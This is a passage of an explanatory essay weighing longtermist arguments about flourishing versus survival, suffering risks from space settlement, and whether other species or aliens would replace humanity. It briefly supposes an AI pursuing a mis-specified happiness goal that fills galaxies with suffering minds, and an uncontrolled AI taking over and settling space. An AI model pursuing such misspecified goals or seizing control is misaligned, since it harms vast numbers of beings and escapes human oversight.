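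History gives some support to this view. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished people cruelly, and often even the victims did not see that these practices were wrong. Today, tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year. People with very different values also think the modern world is going badly wrong, although they disagree about how. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and environmentalists to the loss of species.

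A civilisation with advanced technology would have more ways to go wrong. It might fill the galaxies with machines that feel constant bliss, when friendship, knowledge and achievement are what matter. Or it might waste most of its resources supporting rich and varied lives when only bliss matters. Giving digital minds too few rights, or too many, could be just as bad.

No way of dividing space is clearly safe either. Equal shares would avoid the dangers of a race for territory, but if people could not easily trade their shares, many galaxies would go to people who have no use for them. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of the cosmos as a nature reserve, and anyone who prefers a planet full of happy people to bare rock would consider that an enormous loss.

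One such error could lose most of the future's value if the things that matter multiply together. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.02. They also consider a future whose value is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its expected value is 1/2ᴺ. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03 and the 99.99th percentile is about 0.64, which puts F at about 5%.

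This result depends heavily on the assumption that each factor is as likely to be terrible as excellent. If all five factors scored 0.9, the product would be 0.59. If value is this fragile, it is also hard to improve, because a perfect score on one of the five factors would only double the expected value, from 3% to 6%.

The multiplicative model also gives some support to concentrating power. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the expected value would be about 17% instead of 3%. In the forum discussion, MacAskill pointed out that a single decision-maker would tend to produce this correlation. He said he felt torn, because he also strongly favours liberal and decentralised societies.

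### Values that level off with scale

Whether a common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, using twice as many galaxies equally well is twice as good. *No Easy Eutopia* puts the number of reachable galaxies at 20 billion, twice the figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. On the linear view, an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would therefore achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. A civilisation that filled every reachable galaxy could also fall far short, because the best uses of resources may be many times better than ordinary ones.

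Many people do not value scale in this way. One commenter on MacAskill's forum post thought that going from no sentient beings to some flourishing people matters far more than any further improvement. Others care about variety. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* compares a vast population living many different good lives with one where everyone lives an identical copy of the best life. If only total wellbeing matters, the copies are at least as good, which now troubles MacAskill too. If value levels off as a civilisation grows, a small share of the stars might be enough to get close to the maximum, and F could be high.

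Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views of this kind are still very demanding. If the value of the whole universe levels off, humanity's contribution is probably so small a part of the total that each extra galaxy adds about as much as the one before, so the view works like a linear one in practice. F can be high only if the value of the difference humanity makes levels off, and at a fairly low ceiling.

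Such a view must also combine good and bad. One way is to apply a separate ceiling to each and then subtract the bad from the good. If a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the ceiling for good things, an equal amount of suffering gets at least halfway to the ceiling for bad things. A civilisation with 10²² stars would then lose at least half of the possible value if one star system was full of suffering. The other way is to subtract first and then apply the ceiling. F can then be high, but a vast civilisation evenly balanced between joy and misery could count as mostly great if it gained one good star system.

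These implications are strange, but linear views have strange ones too. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone could reasonably find this harder to accept than a view on which one star system is decisive.

People who are unsure which view is right need some way to combine them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal weight to three views, one linear and two with a ceiling. If extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1 on all three, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on each view with a ceiling and averages 0.53 across the three. If survival always led to such a utopia, F would be 0.53, and with S at 0.8 the ratio would be 3.5 instead of 36.

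Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because it gives linear views less influence the larger the universe is. In the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. This method would then have required cutting the weight of linear views to less than a billionth when making choices on a familiar scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill find two other methods more plausible, both of which give linear views more influence.

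They compared the methods on a choice between two options. The cautious option has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Simple averaging strongly favours the cautious option. Of their two preferred methods, one slightly favours the cautious option and the other strongly favours the bold one. An estimate of F therefore depends on an unsolved problem in ethics as well as on predictions about the future.

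### Whether people would agree on what is good

People might hit even a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers build aeroplanes because they are trying to. In *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether future people will aim for what is best. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill had put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments on this question raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after studying them further he settled on 5–10%.

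People today widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard this as weak evidence of shared values, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants can both support curing a disease, but they would disagree about how to design a new kind of mind. People have also done little moral reflection so far. Small differences between their views may grow with more reflection, just as the distance grows between two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions.

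Past moral progress is not much more reassuring. Some of it happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens cannot do this, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

AI advisers could correct errors of fact and reasoning, which might remove many disagreements. But people may not want advice that challenges their basic values, just as politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook. Great wealth might make people more generous once they have everything they want for themselves, but the evidence for this is poor so far. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

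Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that full agreement is unlikely whether or not moral truths exist. Any such truths may be so alien that people who learn them will not want to act on them, and without them, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently.

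This is a good argument against expecting everyone to agree on exactly the right values, but a weaker argument that F must stay low. If people already cared about suffering, and AI advisers convinced them only that digital minds can suffer, the future could become much better without agreement on what an ideal world would look like.

### Trade and threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in trade than in agreement. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority are total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Similarly, a few people who cared about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat them well, as long as good treatment cost little.

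Trade helps less when each group wants to fill every galaxy with something different. The groups might compromise on minds that are both blissful and wise, for example, but if their ideals are very specific, none of them will gain much. Trade also requires the people with the best values to have something to bargain with, which is less likely if only a few people hold power. This is a reason not to rely on a single decision-maker to get every factor right at once.

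The ability to bargain also makes threats possible. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over resources. Suppose 1% of all resources are used to carry out such threats. The future loses only about two percentage points of its value if good and bad things count equally, but it is worse than nothing if bad things count a hundred times as much. According to a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter, blackmail could remain a problem even as intelligence increases. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked deeply into threats. There is little public research on them, partly because writing about threats could encourage people to make them.

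### Higher estimates of AI risk

Other critics think S is much lower than 80%. In his forum post, MacAskill cited estimates of the chance of extinction this century of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of forecasters with strong records, along with Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential risk this century. A commenter who works on AI alignment objected that nobody who looks at the subject in detail can put the chance of disaster below 10%, and that people become more pessimistic the longer they study it. Another commenter replied that people who reject these fears have little reason to join the field or publish their views, so its members would be pessimistic in any case, but neither commenter had data that could settle the question.

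A higher risk weakens the argument from scale only gradually. If F is 10%, a 50% risk of catastrophe gives a ratio of 9, and the two problems are equal in size only when the risk reaches 90%, which is Colbourn's estimate of the risk of extinction without a moratorium on advanced AI. People who are very pessimistic about AI have reason to reject MacAskill's ranking, but those who put the risk at 20% or 30% do not, unless they also think F is much higher than he does.

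Some commenters raised Millwood's objection that later risks could undo the benefit of surviving now. MacAskill answered that such risks reduce the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion. If L is 0.5, for example, the gains of 0.02 and 0.72 fall to 0.01 and 0.36, and the ratio is still 36. The model leaves out projects that would raise L itself, so this answer does not cover them. MacAskill expected such projects to resemble work on flourishing, for instance by making human decisions wiser. One commenter added that a world that achieved lasting safety would probably need to be well coordinated, and so might flourish too.

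### What counts as failure

The most basic objection is that MacAskill sets the standard so high that almost any future fails. One commenter doubted that near-best futures are hard to reach, arguing that the people living in a future will be much more intelligent than we are and should judge it themselves. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could engineer themselves or their descendants to be satisfied with very little, so the inhabitants' approval is weak evidence that a future is good.

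F is low only if a few possible futures are far better than the rest. Measuring against a one-in-10,000 future is not enough by itself, since F would be about 50% if surviving futures were equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. When a few futures are far better, F can depend heavily on the exact cut-off. Suppose nearly all surviving futures are worth 1 unit and a rare kind is worth 100. If the rare kind has a 1-in-5,000 chance, it sets the standard and F is about 1%. If it has a 1-in-20,000 chance, it lies beyond the 99.99th percentile, so an ordinary future sets the standard and F is about 100%. The average value of the future is nearly the same in both cases. A donor can avoid this problem by asking how much a project would improve that average, since the answer does not depend on the standard.

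The line between survival and failure is also partly arbitrary. In Bentham's Bulldog's example, the mediocre futures are worth 1% of the best, so they count as survival because the threshold for failure is 0.1%. If the threshold were 2%, they would count as failures. S would then fall from 0.9 to 0.09, F would rise from 11% to 100%, and the entire problem would become one of survival.

Defenders of Bostrom's rule could then call these mediocre futures existential catastrophes, as they do with permanent regimes. By Greaves's definition, an event that fixed the future at 1% in this example would qualify if the threshold were a loss of 50% of expected value, and would narrowly miss a threshold of 90%. Whatever these futures are called, they lower expected value by about 0.80, while the risk of extinction lowers it by about 0.01.

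## The case that expansion into space could do more harm than good

MacAskill and Trammell's model assumes that the average surviving future, F, is better than no future at all. If F were −0.1 instead of 0.1, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 90% would lower the expected value of the future from −0.08 to −0.09. Some researchers think F may in fact be negative. They fear that settling space will multiply suffering, so that preventing extinction does little good, or even harm, unless it also makes the surviving future less cruel.

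A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor described such risks and complained that people usually discuss the future as a choice between extinction and utopia, forgetting that humanity could survive without reaching utopia. An s-risk need not be an existential catastrophe. Suppose a future contains 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ miserable ones. Only one being in ten billion is miserable, so on many views the future keeps nearly all its value, even though the miserable beings outnumber the people alive today by more than a million billion to one.

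### Where the suffering would come from

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay last updated in 2019, Tomasik (2011) estimated about a 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. This estimate leaves out happiness, so it is not the chance that settling space would be bad overall.

Wildlife is one source of suffering. Many wild animals have far more offspring than can survive, and most of the young die soon after birth, often painfully. Settlers might bring animals to other planets, or people might send out capsules of simple life, as Fitzgerald proposes. Tomasik worries more about the capsules, because making a planet habitable would take at least thousands of years, and digital minds, which do not need habitable planets, should arrive much sooner.

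People could also travel to other worlds to help animals that already suffer there, which the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik doubts that these would make up for the harm. Nobody has found any such animals, and environmentalists might want to leave them alone. The energy available in space also supports the pessimistic view, because only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output reaches Earth. A civilisation that used the Sun's full output for computing would match all the suffering on Earth today even if its computers produced only one two-billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as Earth's sunlight now supports.

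Those computers are the second possible source of suffering. Scientists might simulate the evolution of life on millions of planets, including painful deaths. AI systems might also contain smaller programs that learn from something like pain, and the companies or people running the systems might care more about profit than about whether those programs suffered. Even well-meaning developers could do great harm by getting an AI's goal slightly wrong. An AI told to create as many happy minds as possible, but given a wrong definition of happiness, might fill galaxies with minds that suffer. An AI whose goal had nothing to do with minds would have less reason to create so many.

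A third concern is conflict. The threats that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe could extend to creating minds in agony, and someone might carry out such a threat so that their next one is believed. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), expected such conflicts to use few resources, because they leave everyone worse off. But people often fail to make deals that would benefit both sides, for instance because each side misjudges how far the other will go. Torres and Ćirković have debated a related danger, war between distant colonies.

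### How much suffering weighs, and how likely it is

Someone may think that expansion would do more harm than good because of a moral belief that suffering matters more than happiness, or an empirical belief that expansion will probably go badly. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, separates these beliefs using two ratios that Althaus proposed. The first is how much happiness a person thinks is needed to make up for each unit of suffering. The second is how much happiness they expect the future to contain for each unit of suffering. The future looks good to them if the second ratio is higher than the first.

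Althaus suggested estimating the first ratio by considering a world in which 100 people suffer extremely while other people, who are kind and intelligent, live in a utopia. The more people you would require in the utopia before creating this world, the more weight you give to suffering. Some people would refuse to create it however many there were.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the two beliefs combine. A good expansion contains 100 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, a bad one contains 5 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, and extinction is worth zero.

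| Weight of suffering relative to happiness | 10% chance that expansion goes badly | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +83.7 | +26.5 | −16.4 |
| 10 | +22.5 | −207.5 | −380 |
| 100 | −589.5 | −2,547.5 | −4,016 |

Someone who gives the two equal weight should welcome expansion unless the chance of a bad one is above about 69%. If suffering counts ten times as much, that threshold falls to about 14%. If it counts a hundred times as much, expansion does more harm than good whatever the chance of a bad one, because even a good expansion is worth −100.

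Downside-focused views make preventing bad things the main priority in practice. Gottlieb describes several versions. On the strongest, only suffering counts. On another, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can make up for suffering above a certain intensity. The mildest version, which Gottlieb finds the most plausible, gives suffering extra weight.

One argument for these views starts from a problem with adding up happiness and suffering and weighing them equally. Imagine a world of very happy people who never suffer. A second world contains a larger number of people in constant agony, along with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If that population is large enough, the second world has the higher total and so counts as better. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The mildest downside-focused view, which only gives suffering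 more weight, does not avoid it. If suffering counts ten times as much, ten times as many barely happy people will restore the result. The argument therefore supports only the stronger versions, which are also hard to accept. If no happiness can make up for the worst agony, an empty universe is better than a galaxy of flourishing people in which one person suffers such agony.

Each side suspects the other of bias. Evolution favours animals that want to go on living whatever their lives are like, which may lead people to overrate survival. But people are bad at imagining very large numbers, so they may underrate the happiness of trillions.

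A person can also reach the pessimistic conclusion without giving suffering extra weight. Richard Pettigrew, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, accepts longtermists' values for the sake of argument but rejects their rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value. He prefers a rule that gives more weight to worse outcomes, and finds that such rules sometimes favour extinction. The top row of the table, which assumes a 50% chance of a bad expansion, has an expected value of +26.5. If a cautious person gives the bad outcome a weight of 75% instead, the total falls to −9.25.

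### Whether future beings would be conscious

None of these calculations applies to beings that cannot feel anything. Gottlieb argues that a being can be better or worse off only if it is capable of consciousness, meaning there is something it is like to be that being. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has claimed that microbes have as much intrinsic worth as any other species. Gottlieb replies that we would have a reason to study any microbes on Mars before settling there, but that they have no welfare to count against settlement. By this standard, sending microbes to a lifeless planet harms nobody until something there evolves the ability to feel.

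The question of consciousness matters most for computers. If no program can be conscious, the simulations and learning programs that Tomasik fears would be harmless, and the main remaining danger would be to people and animals. But there would also be no hope of vast numbers of happy digital minds. Expansion could then do both less harm and less good. This would change whether expansion looks good or bad overall only for someone who expected digital minds to fare much better or worse than biological ones.

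Gottlieb also defines a suffering catastrophe more narrowly, counting a future as one only if lives on the whole are vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. Settling space would increase total suffering even if it went well, because more people would be alive, but that alone would not meet the definition. Nor would the future with 10³⁵ happy beings, although Althaus and Gloor would still be concerned about the 10²⁵ miserable ones.

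Gottlieb tentatively concludes, with low confidence, that humanity should settle space. Much of today's suffering is a by-product of getting something cheaply. People farm chickens in cruel conditions because they want cheap meat, and if a laboratory could grow equally good meat for less, most of them would have no reason to choose cruelty. Settlement might speed up the switch to laboratory-grown meat, since raising cows on Mars would be impractical. This is a fair point about meat, but factory farming was itself a new technology that hardly anyone foresaw in 1900. Ending one kind of by-product suffering with technology gives little assurance about the next kind, especially if the victims are programs that look nothing like animals.

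### The case that preventing extinction is good on balance

Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave the most detailed reply to the pessimists. They counted happiness as well as suffering and assumed that nearly all the future's value, good or bad, lies in settled space.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz began by modelling what would happen if today's world simply spread to other planets. Most people seem content with their lives, and most factory-farmed animals probably have lives not worth living. Wild animals are harder to judge and far more numerous, with about 10,000 vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders for every human, so the result depends on how much an insect counts. In the model, spreading today's world was good if they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, and bad if they used the square root of that number. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a honeybee about a million,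 so a human counts for as much as 86,000 bees by the first method and only about 290 by the second. Nobody knows which method is better, or whether either is right.

They placed more hope in what future people will want. Future people might share the values we would hold after careful thought, or they might care about things that seem pointless to us, but they are very unlikely to want exactly the opposite of what we want. An AI that cares only about making paperclips, for example, has no particular wish to hurt anyone. Far more people would like strangers to be happy than to suffer, so future people would spend much more on creating happiness than on creating suffering for its own sake.

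Most suffering would then be a by-product, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued that deliberate efforts to create happiness could outweigh it. With the same energy, a mind designed for happiness might produce far more happiness than a mind designed for work would produce suffering. If 99% of resources went to work that caused one unit of suffering per percentage point, and altruists used the remaining 1% to create 1,000 units of happiness, happiness would exceed suffering by about ten to one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concluded that settlement has positive expected value on most, but not an overwhelming majority, of the views that judge the world by the welfare of those in it.

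Critics reply that happiness may be much harder to produce than suffering. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compared a world of intense but mindless pleasure with one of intense pain. The first seems slightly good and the second seems terrible. If a good life also needs friendship, knowledge and freedom, altruists would get much less value from each unit of energy, while pain would be just as bad. If their 1% produced only 50 units of value instead of 1,000, the 99 units of suffering would outweigh it, even for someone who gives both equal weight. Anyone who accepts Moorhouse and MacAskill's view that the best futures are a narrow target should take this objection seriously, because the many futures that miss the target could be worse than mediocre.

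Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argued that survival could reduce suffering that already exists. They assumed a 20% chance of discovering that the universe is already full of beings we should care about, in which case altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on relieving suffering. They also guessed that people would spend 40 times as much on altruism as on deliberately causing harm. On these assumptions, expected spending on relief equals about 5% of altruistic spending and deliberate harm equals 2.5%, so even someone who cares only about suffering should want humanity to survive.

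This result depends heavily on the factor of 40, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz called a wild guess. Relief and harm are equal at a ratio of about 21 to 1. At 10 to 1, harm takes up 10% and relief 4.5%. Critics find 40 too optimistic, partly because people who believe they are helping may spread life, and suffering along with it. More seriously, the estimate includes only the new suffering that people cause on purpose and leaves out the by-product suffering from simulations and useful programs, which is much of what Tomasik fears.

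In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus questions whether anyone is entitled to assume that the long-term future is good on average. The neuron example supports this doubt, since a technical choice about insects was enough to reverse the result.

### Whether survivors could decide not to expand

Someone who is unsure whether expansion would be good might still want humanity to survive so that wiser people can decide later. Those people could still decide against it, whereas extinction would permanently prevent any decision. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

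Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought this benefit was real but small. To turn down space for moral reasons, future people would need better values than ours and a better understanding of what settlement would be like. They would also have to give up the profits and stop every company and country from launching. People who could do all this would probably settle space fairly well anyway. The worst futures are those controlled by rulers or AI systems that do not care about suffering, and these would not hold back from settling space.

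They illustrated the point with invented values for a hypothetical person. This person thinks a suffering-focused view and a balanced view are equally likely to be correct, and that good and indifferent agents are equally likely to control the future.

| Correct moral view | Indifferent agents settle space | Good agents settle space | Good agents may choose not to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | −100 | −10 | 0 |
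| Balanced | −5 | 100 | 100 |

If the good agents always settle space, the average value across the four cases is −3.75. If they can decline, it rises to −1.25, so the option to decline is worth 2.5 units. The worst case remains −100 either way. In a separate model, where the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated the option value at 0.07.

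The option is worth more to someone who trusts future people but is unsure which moral view is right. If the chance of good agents in the table is 90%, the option is worth 4.5 units. But the future is then worth about 35 units even without the option, so the option is no longer needed to justify survival. It would change the conclusion only for someone who already estimated the future's value to be close to zero without it.

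Tomasik is more pessimistic about what survivors would choose. Tomasik expects that if people discovered a huge new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which would suffer terribly. On this view, even people in a fairly decent society would follow the human impulse to create life rather than hold back.

### Extinction work has other effects

So far the argument has concerned an imaginary button that lowers the risk of extinction and changes nothing else. Real projects to prevent pandemics and nuclear war also prevent disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people without ending civilisation, and such disasters are much more likely than extinction. The survivors of such a disaster might have crueller values, or might race to build dangerous AI in a world short of resources. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimated that preventing these smaller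 disasters has half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction.

This makes a large difference to a pessimist. One critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave only a 30% chance that pressing the button would do good, but a 75% chance that existing work against extinction does good overall. The higher figure came mostly from work on AI alignment. An AI that killed everyone would probably settle space and might cause vast suffering in the process, so someone who fears bad expansion has reason to want AI controlled. Extinction from a virus would not have the same effect, although what might replace us is uncertain.

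However, side effects are a weaker reason to prioritize preventing extinction. If the main benefit of a peace project is that it makes the future less cruel, a donor can look for the project that does this best, whether or not it also lowers the risk of extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz still thought work against extinction should be a key part of longtermist work, because it seemed more urgent than most other ways of improving the future and likely to achieve more for the same effort. They did not claim to have settled the comparison, and thought people with strongly downside-focused views would plausibly do better to improve the future in other ways.

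They also considered the views least favourable to survival, those of someone who gives great weight to suffering, holds unusual values and expects never to change them. They thought that, on these views, targeted work against extinction would be roughly neutral, though preventing an AI takeover would probably still be good.

### What the pessimists recommend

Pessimists about expansion do not recommend bringing about extinction. Gloor, quoted by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, calls work against extinction, except AI alignment, "unpromising" for downside-focused people, and says some of it may even do harm from their point of view. He is discussing which work to fund, and does not suggest working against humanity's survival. Pearce, who also strongly opposes suffering, considers it unhelpful even to contemplate destroying civilisation, because only humans or their successors could end the cruelty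 of nature.

Tomasik argues that people who want to reduce suffering should not try to stop space settlement, because someone will probably develop the technology anyway, and the people who do will hold most of the power. Tomasik proposes a bargain in which those who fear expansion accept it, and its supporters take precautions against suffering in return. If fighting settlement had a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering it would cause, and bargaining had a 30% chance of preventing a fifth of it, bargaining would prevent six times as much in expectation.

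The bargain is also safer if the pessimists are wrong. Tomasik gives a 30% chance that expansion would reduce suffering overall, in which case stopping it would be a mistake even by the pessimists' own standards. Nearly everyone already wants to prevent suffering, but if the public associated the cause with hostility to human survival, people might stop listening to its other proposals. Violence would be worse still, because a failed attempt to cause extinction could leave a crueller world that settles space anyway.

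Tomasik compares the conflict between people who fear expansion and those who support it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better over time by cooperating. In tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the most successful strategies never betrayed first but did retaliate. Tomasik concludes that people who fear expansion should likewise begin by cooperating, and reconsider if its supporters ignore their concerns. For example, two groups that fund opposing campaigns could both cancel them and give the money to a project they agree on.

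The precautions could be fairly modest. Settlers could agree not to spread wildlife, and researchers could avoid creating simulations and programs that might suffer. Anthis, in *Brief Thoughts on the Prioritization of Quality Risks*, prioritizes widening the range of beings that people care about, and points to work by Althaus and Tobias Baumann on the long-term danger from malevolent people. Many people who are optimistic about space could support these measures too. A ban on cruel simulations would require them to give up little, and in their view it would make an already good future better.

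## What human extinction would leave behind

Most of the comparisons so far have given extinction a value of zero, which assumes that nobody else would ever settle space. MacAskill doubts this. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he estimated a more than 50% chance that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he still saw a chance of around 50% that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Preventing human extinction would then mainly affect who lives there, and might be worth 75% less than it seems.

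The 75% follows if both chances are exactly 50%. Our region stays empty only if no other species rebuilds and no aliens come, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If any replacement would be as good as humanity, extinction loses only a quarter of the future's expected value. More generally, let p be the chance that another species rebuilds, a the chance that aliens come if none does, and k the value of a replacement civilisation relative to a human one. The share of value that extinction destroys is:

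1 − k × [p + (1 − p) × a]

With p and a at 0.5, the loss is 25% if k is 1, 62.5% if k is 0.5 and 85% if k is 0.2. If k is above 4/3, extinction is an improvement. MacAskill suggested k = 1 as a natural assumption for someone with no idea how a non-human civilisation would turn out, but suspected most readers would expect aliens and other species to do worse than humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also thought that settlement by another species, aliens or uncontrolled AI might be worse on average. Someone who agrees can accept both of MacAskill's probabilities and still think that preventing extinction has most of its value.

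### Whether another species would rebuild

Earth will probably remain habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, the figure used in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). If a technological species is equally likely to evolve at any time in that period, MacAskill's 50% chance that one evolves is right if the average wait is about 1.6 billion years. If the average wait is 50 billion years, the chance is 2%.

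Evolution has produced eyes and wings many times, but cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the inventions of the last, has produced technology only once, in our own lineage. That single case is weak evidence about how hard it is for technology to arise, because any species able to wonder about this must belong to a lineage where it happened.

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter proposed a model in which life has to pass through several "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n of them in time T is proportional to Tⁿ. On the few planets where all of them happen in time, each takes about equally long on average, however improbable it was. Hanson and colleagues apply this model to Earth, which they take to be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. They estimate about four hard steps so far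 from the 1.1 billion years that remain, and about twelve from the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear. They use six as a cautious middle estimate, so each step should have taken around 770 million years.

Another species is likely to replace us only if no hard step lies between an ordinary mammal and a technological civilisation. The small mammals that survived the dinosaurs' extinction evolved into humans in about 66 million years. If there were six hard steps, any given step would be this short only about 7% of the time, so the last stage was probably easier. But if the crucial step was the evolution of a certain kind of brain, it may have begun with the first animals, roughly 600 million years ago, and that interval is close to what the model predicts for a hard step.

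Kipping (2026) notes in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that Mills and colleagues "forcefully challenged" the model in 2025. They proposed that humans appeared when they did because Earth's environment had only recently become suitable, not because several unlikely evolutionary steps had to happen first. If they are right, the conditions for intelligence already exist on Earth, and MacAskill's 50% estimate may be too low.

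What extinction would leave behind also depends on its cause. In a footnote, MacAskill warns that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also seriously threaten the planet's long-term habitability. Evolution would have much further to go to produce intelligent life again after a disaster that destroyed most complex life than after a virus that infected only humans and left apes, elephants and crows alive.

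### Whether aliens would come

MacAskill cites two models in his estimate for aliens. One is by Hanson and colleagues, who define "grabby" civilisations as ones that expand fast, visibly change the regions they hold and never give them up. No civilisation like ours can begin in a region that grabby aliens already control.

Hanson and colleagues' evidence is that humans seem to have arrived very early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting 2,000 times as long. If intelligence requires many hard steps, most civilisations should arise in the distant future, on longer-lived planets. They calculate that more than 99% of advanced life would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby aliens would explain why humans are so early, because they would soon fill the universe, and any civilisation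 that begins in an empty region has to begin before then.

Hanson and colleagues fitted the model to the data and found that grabby civilisations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume. We could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. On this model, aliens would almost certainly take our place if we went extinct. Humanity's share would also be far smaller than the 10 billion galaxies that MacAskill and Moorhouse count as within reach, which lowers the stakes of both surviving and flourishing.

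A sceptic can explain our early arrival by arguing that planets around small, long-lived stars may be uninhabitable, for instance because flares strip away their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that this works only if it rules out almost all small stars, and that life might take very different paths elsewhere, such as on ocean worlds. The puzzle of our early arrival also depends on hard steps, which Mills and colleagues challenge. Their work therefore makes a successor on Earth more likely but weakens one reason to believe in grabby aliens.

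The other model comes from *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020). Olson starts with almost complete uncertainty about how often expanding civilisations appear, giving equal weight to every order of magnitude. Two considerations then narrow the range. If such civilisations were very common, one would have overrun our galaxy long ago. If they were very rare, civilisations like ours would probably be rare too, which would make our existence more surprising. The second relies on the Self-Indication Assumption, a rule that favours theories on which observers like us are more likely to exist.

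In Olson's formula, the unsettled share of the universe is e^(−X), where X is proportional to how often expanding civilisations appear. After taking both considerations into account, X follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The unsettled share is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, with an average of 50%. This average is close to Hanson and colleagues' figure, though Olson's calculation does not use hard steps.

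The estimate depends on the Self-Indication Assumption, which is controversial. Someone who rejects it and considers only that our galaxy is empty has no reason to discount very low rates. Olson's starting point then leaves much of the probability on worlds where nobody will ever reach us.

Kipping models anything that spreads from galaxy to galaxy and leaves no room for new observers, such as self-copying probes. If these travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe is full today if about one galaxy in a million has launched them. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. By the same formula, a launch rate ten times higher would fill 99.9% of the universe by now, and a rate ten times lower would fill less than 7%. A half-full universe therefore requires a rate within a small range, but nobody knows the true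 rate to within many orders of magnitude. The condition in MacAskill's question is slightly easier to meet, because aliens have billions of years left to arrive.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) treats humanity as a single data point and so estimates an average of one civilisation per observable universe. If the number follows a Poisson distribution, and given that at least one exists, the chance of a second is 42%. This doesn't necessarily support MacAskill's figure, because a second civilisation could exist in the observable universe and still be too far away ever to reach us.

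Nobody has seen any sign of alien expansion. Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby aliens must travel very fast, since we would otherwise see them coming. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions this inference because machine industry might spread without producing anything bright enough for astronomers to notice. If so, an empty-looking sky would be weaker evidence that no aliens are on their way.

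MacAskill's two probabilities also depend on each other, because a successor on Earth and alien neighbours are both more likely if intelligence evolves easily. Suppose the probabilities are either both 90% or both 10%, with an equal chance of each case. Both still average 50%, but the chance that space stays empty is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 41%, not 25%. Extinction then destroys 41% of the future's value, so the discount on preventing it is 59%. MacAskill's 75% is correct only if the 50% for aliens already assumes that no successor evolves on Earth.

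### How replacements change survival and flourishing

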